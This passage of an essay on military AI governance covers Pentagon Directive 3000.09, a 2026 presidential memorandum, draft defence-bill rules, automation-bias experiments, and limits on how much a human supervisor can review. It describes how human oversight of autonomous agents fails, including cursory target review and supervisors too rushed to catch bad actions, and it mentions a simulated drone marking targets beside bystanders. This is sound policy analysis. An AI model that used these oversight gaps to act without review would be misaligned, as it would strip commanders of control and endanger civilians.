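The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that picks its own targets can comply if people exercised enough judgment in deciding where, when and against what to use it, so a person need not approve every shot, though people often read the directive that way. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive much of that review when there is an urgent military need.

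Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that nobody has clearly defined "appropriate levels". That gives a lot of discretion to the department, which wrote the directive and can rewrite it.

President Trump ordered it to do so on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update, followed by annual reviews. It says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text since, although it could have issued one internally.

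According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and any waiver can last only a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this is widely seen as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

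Part of this is justified, because a navy can't depend on an agent that a company could switch off during a crisis. But if a supplier's refusal to remove an ethical limit counts as limiting the government's use, the same terms also take away the supplier's power to keep that limit in place. The memorandum does call for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of its White House fact sheet, but a system can be all of these and still do whatever its owner wants.

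### Guardrails in the defence bill

Congress could set limits in law that the Pentagon can't loosen by itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or shut them down, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also make the directive's review process law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

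The repository may be the most useful of these for architecture-level limits, because a navy that found a gap in its rules would currently have little reason to tell anyone else. The testing rules are sound as written, but the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office assigned to do the work.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Senator Mark Kelly's provision would in effect override the president's memorandum by preserving human involvement in the "kill chain". That claim seems too strong, because the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A person could set the mission, let the weapon choose its targets, and still satisfy much of the text.

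The bill may not become law anyway. The House passed its own version in July by 216 to 212, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, even though members of their own party had drafted most of the AI rules. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass one before 3 January 2027, the bills expire, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses starts again. Lawmakers were still pressing to add provisions at the end of November, though on chip exports rather than weapons (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

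Even a statute has to be enforced. War on the Rocks notes that the administration has disputed or refused to follow some of Congress's recent directions on defence, and that Congress would have to respond through its control of funding, hearings or impeachment. For example, it could withhold funds for an agent until the department shows that the limits are switched on.

International law will take longer. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* reports that in November the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", and the accord may not be binding.

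### Watching a machine that is usually right

A human supervisor may not catch the problems that arise when the limits have gaps or their owner loosens them. Experiments suggest that people often miss such problems because they come to rely on a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. A supervisor might therefore fail to notice the eight people in the boat and the six on the door behind it.

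In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a classic test of whether people catch a computer's mistakes, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. All the students could see the gauges, which were always correct, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

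Watch officers have more experience than students, but experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
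|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced readers did much better than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but they still failed on more than half of them. Their 46% success rate is a rough estimate because the group was small. The task was also easier than supervising at night in the strait, since the readers weren't under fire and the scans didn't move.

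A navy could partly address this by slipping flawed plans into the agent's queue and measuring how many its officers catch, much as airport security managers project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert. The navy would then at least know how reliable its officers' review was. It could also show officers the sensor readings before the agent's conclusion, though this takes time.

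The opposite failure occurs when an officer learns from false alarms to dismiss real ones. Both habits are reasonable given the machine's average record, but they fail in the unusual cases that the supervisor is there to handle.

### Too little time to look

A supervisor can only catch what they have time to examine. Suppose the agent takes *n* actions in an hour, a proper review takes *t* minutes, and the officer spots a share *c* of the bad actions they review. If there isn't time to review everything, and the officer chooses at random, the share of all bad actions that they catch is

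60*c* / (*nt*)

With 120 actions an hour, two minutes for each review and *c* at one half, the officer reviews 30 actions and catches one bad action in eight. Reviewing all 120 would leave 30 seconds for each, and *c* would presumably fall.

Something like this may already have happened in war. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that human reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected the account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, humans were involved throughout, but their review was often cursory.

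It helps if the officer reviews only the irreversible actions and the agent takes the reversible ones freely. In the strait, the agent could send a drone without approval, because the officer can recall it half an hour later. It would need approval to raise a base's alert level, because the patrol boat's captain will have seen the change by then and may already be reacting. If only 10 of the 120 actions are irreversible, the officer has six minutes for each. A component other than the planner has to decide which actions are reversible, as with declaring an emergency in the flood.

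None of this helps the flood agent while it is out of contact. Its supervisor sees the night's decisions in batches, after the boats have left. The supervisor could still use those few minutes well by changing the mission, for example by telling the agent to stop using a street, rather than judging trips one by one.

So light supervision can fill some gaps in the limits, but mainly when the agent is slow and its actions are reversible, which is when the limits matter least.

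### An action nobody chose

Suppose the flood agent sends a boat to the wrong street and three people drown. No person chose the route; the planner picked it from thousands of candidates. The engineers wrote a reasonable rule, the supervisor was out of contact, and the emergency service bought a system that had passed its tests.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons create the worst form of this problem. In his view, it is unfair to blame the programmers for a decision they couldn't predict or the commander for one they didn't control, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death.

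His argument works less well for an organisation that knew the odds. If testing shows that an agent breaks its rules once in 10,000 missions, and a commander sends it on 20,000, the commander has chosen to allow about two breaches without knowing when they will happen. People hold factory owners responsible for risks like this without asking who caused a particular accident. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody measured the risk, although somebody still made the decision not to measure it.

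The law can assign responsibility in advance. The president's memorandum puts accountability for AI in the chain of command, and Arkin's responsibility advisor would have people accept responsibility before the mission starts. Vanderelst and Winfield also insist that responsibility always lies with people, because robots are tools. The danger is that the blame falls on whoever was closest to the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch, alone, a machine that rarely needed her, and people are very bad at that kind of task.

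A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows how widely responsibility can spread. It killed 175 people, most of them young girls, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report. Some people suspected Claude's involvement, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker put more of the blame on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and the officials behind it. According to Baker, Maven relied on old information that placed the school in a Revolutionary Guard compound, though it was no longer part of the compound by 2016. "People failed to update a database," he wrote, and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. Any officer who approved the strike using the same database would have seen a military compound.

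The records that the Senate committee wants would help investigators trace the error to the database after such a strike and see who did what. A court would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to a clerk, a contractor or a general.

### Would a machine behave better than a soldier?

Arkin would object that all this compares machines with an ideal instead of with frightened young soldiers, who are the actual alternative. He argues that a robot can hold fire until it is sure because it doesn't need to protect itself. He adds that it feels no anger when a comrade dies, isn't prone to fitting new facts to its expectations as people under stress are, and could report soldiers who commit crimes.

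He cites a 2006 survey by U.S. Army medical researchers of about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them. These are questionnaire answers rather than counts of crimes, but they show that having a human in the loop does not guarantee humane treatment.

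The comparison is still lopsided because it sets real soldiers at their worst against a machine that can tell a civilian from a combatant, an ability that Arkin's own experiments assumed and did not show. The simulated drone in Diller and colleagues' tests marked targets beside bystanders even though it felt no anger. A military also doesn't have to choose between a frightened soldier and an autonomous machine. An operator who flies a drone from another continent isn't in danger, and a governor could block that operator's unlawful shots as easily as a planner's, so much of what Arkin wants is available with a person still making the decision.

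A machine that kills fewer civilians per engagement might not reduce total civilian deaths, either. If it kills half as many per engagement as soldiers do, but its owners use force three times as often because no soldiers are at risk, civilian deaths rise by half.

Critics also point out that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, without a rule telling him to, landed between American troops and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing, and got some of the villagers out. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not behave like Thompson, and a machine with a working limit might well have done better. But commanders couldn't have switched off Thompson's conscience beforehand, whereas two signatures are enough to override Arkin's governor.
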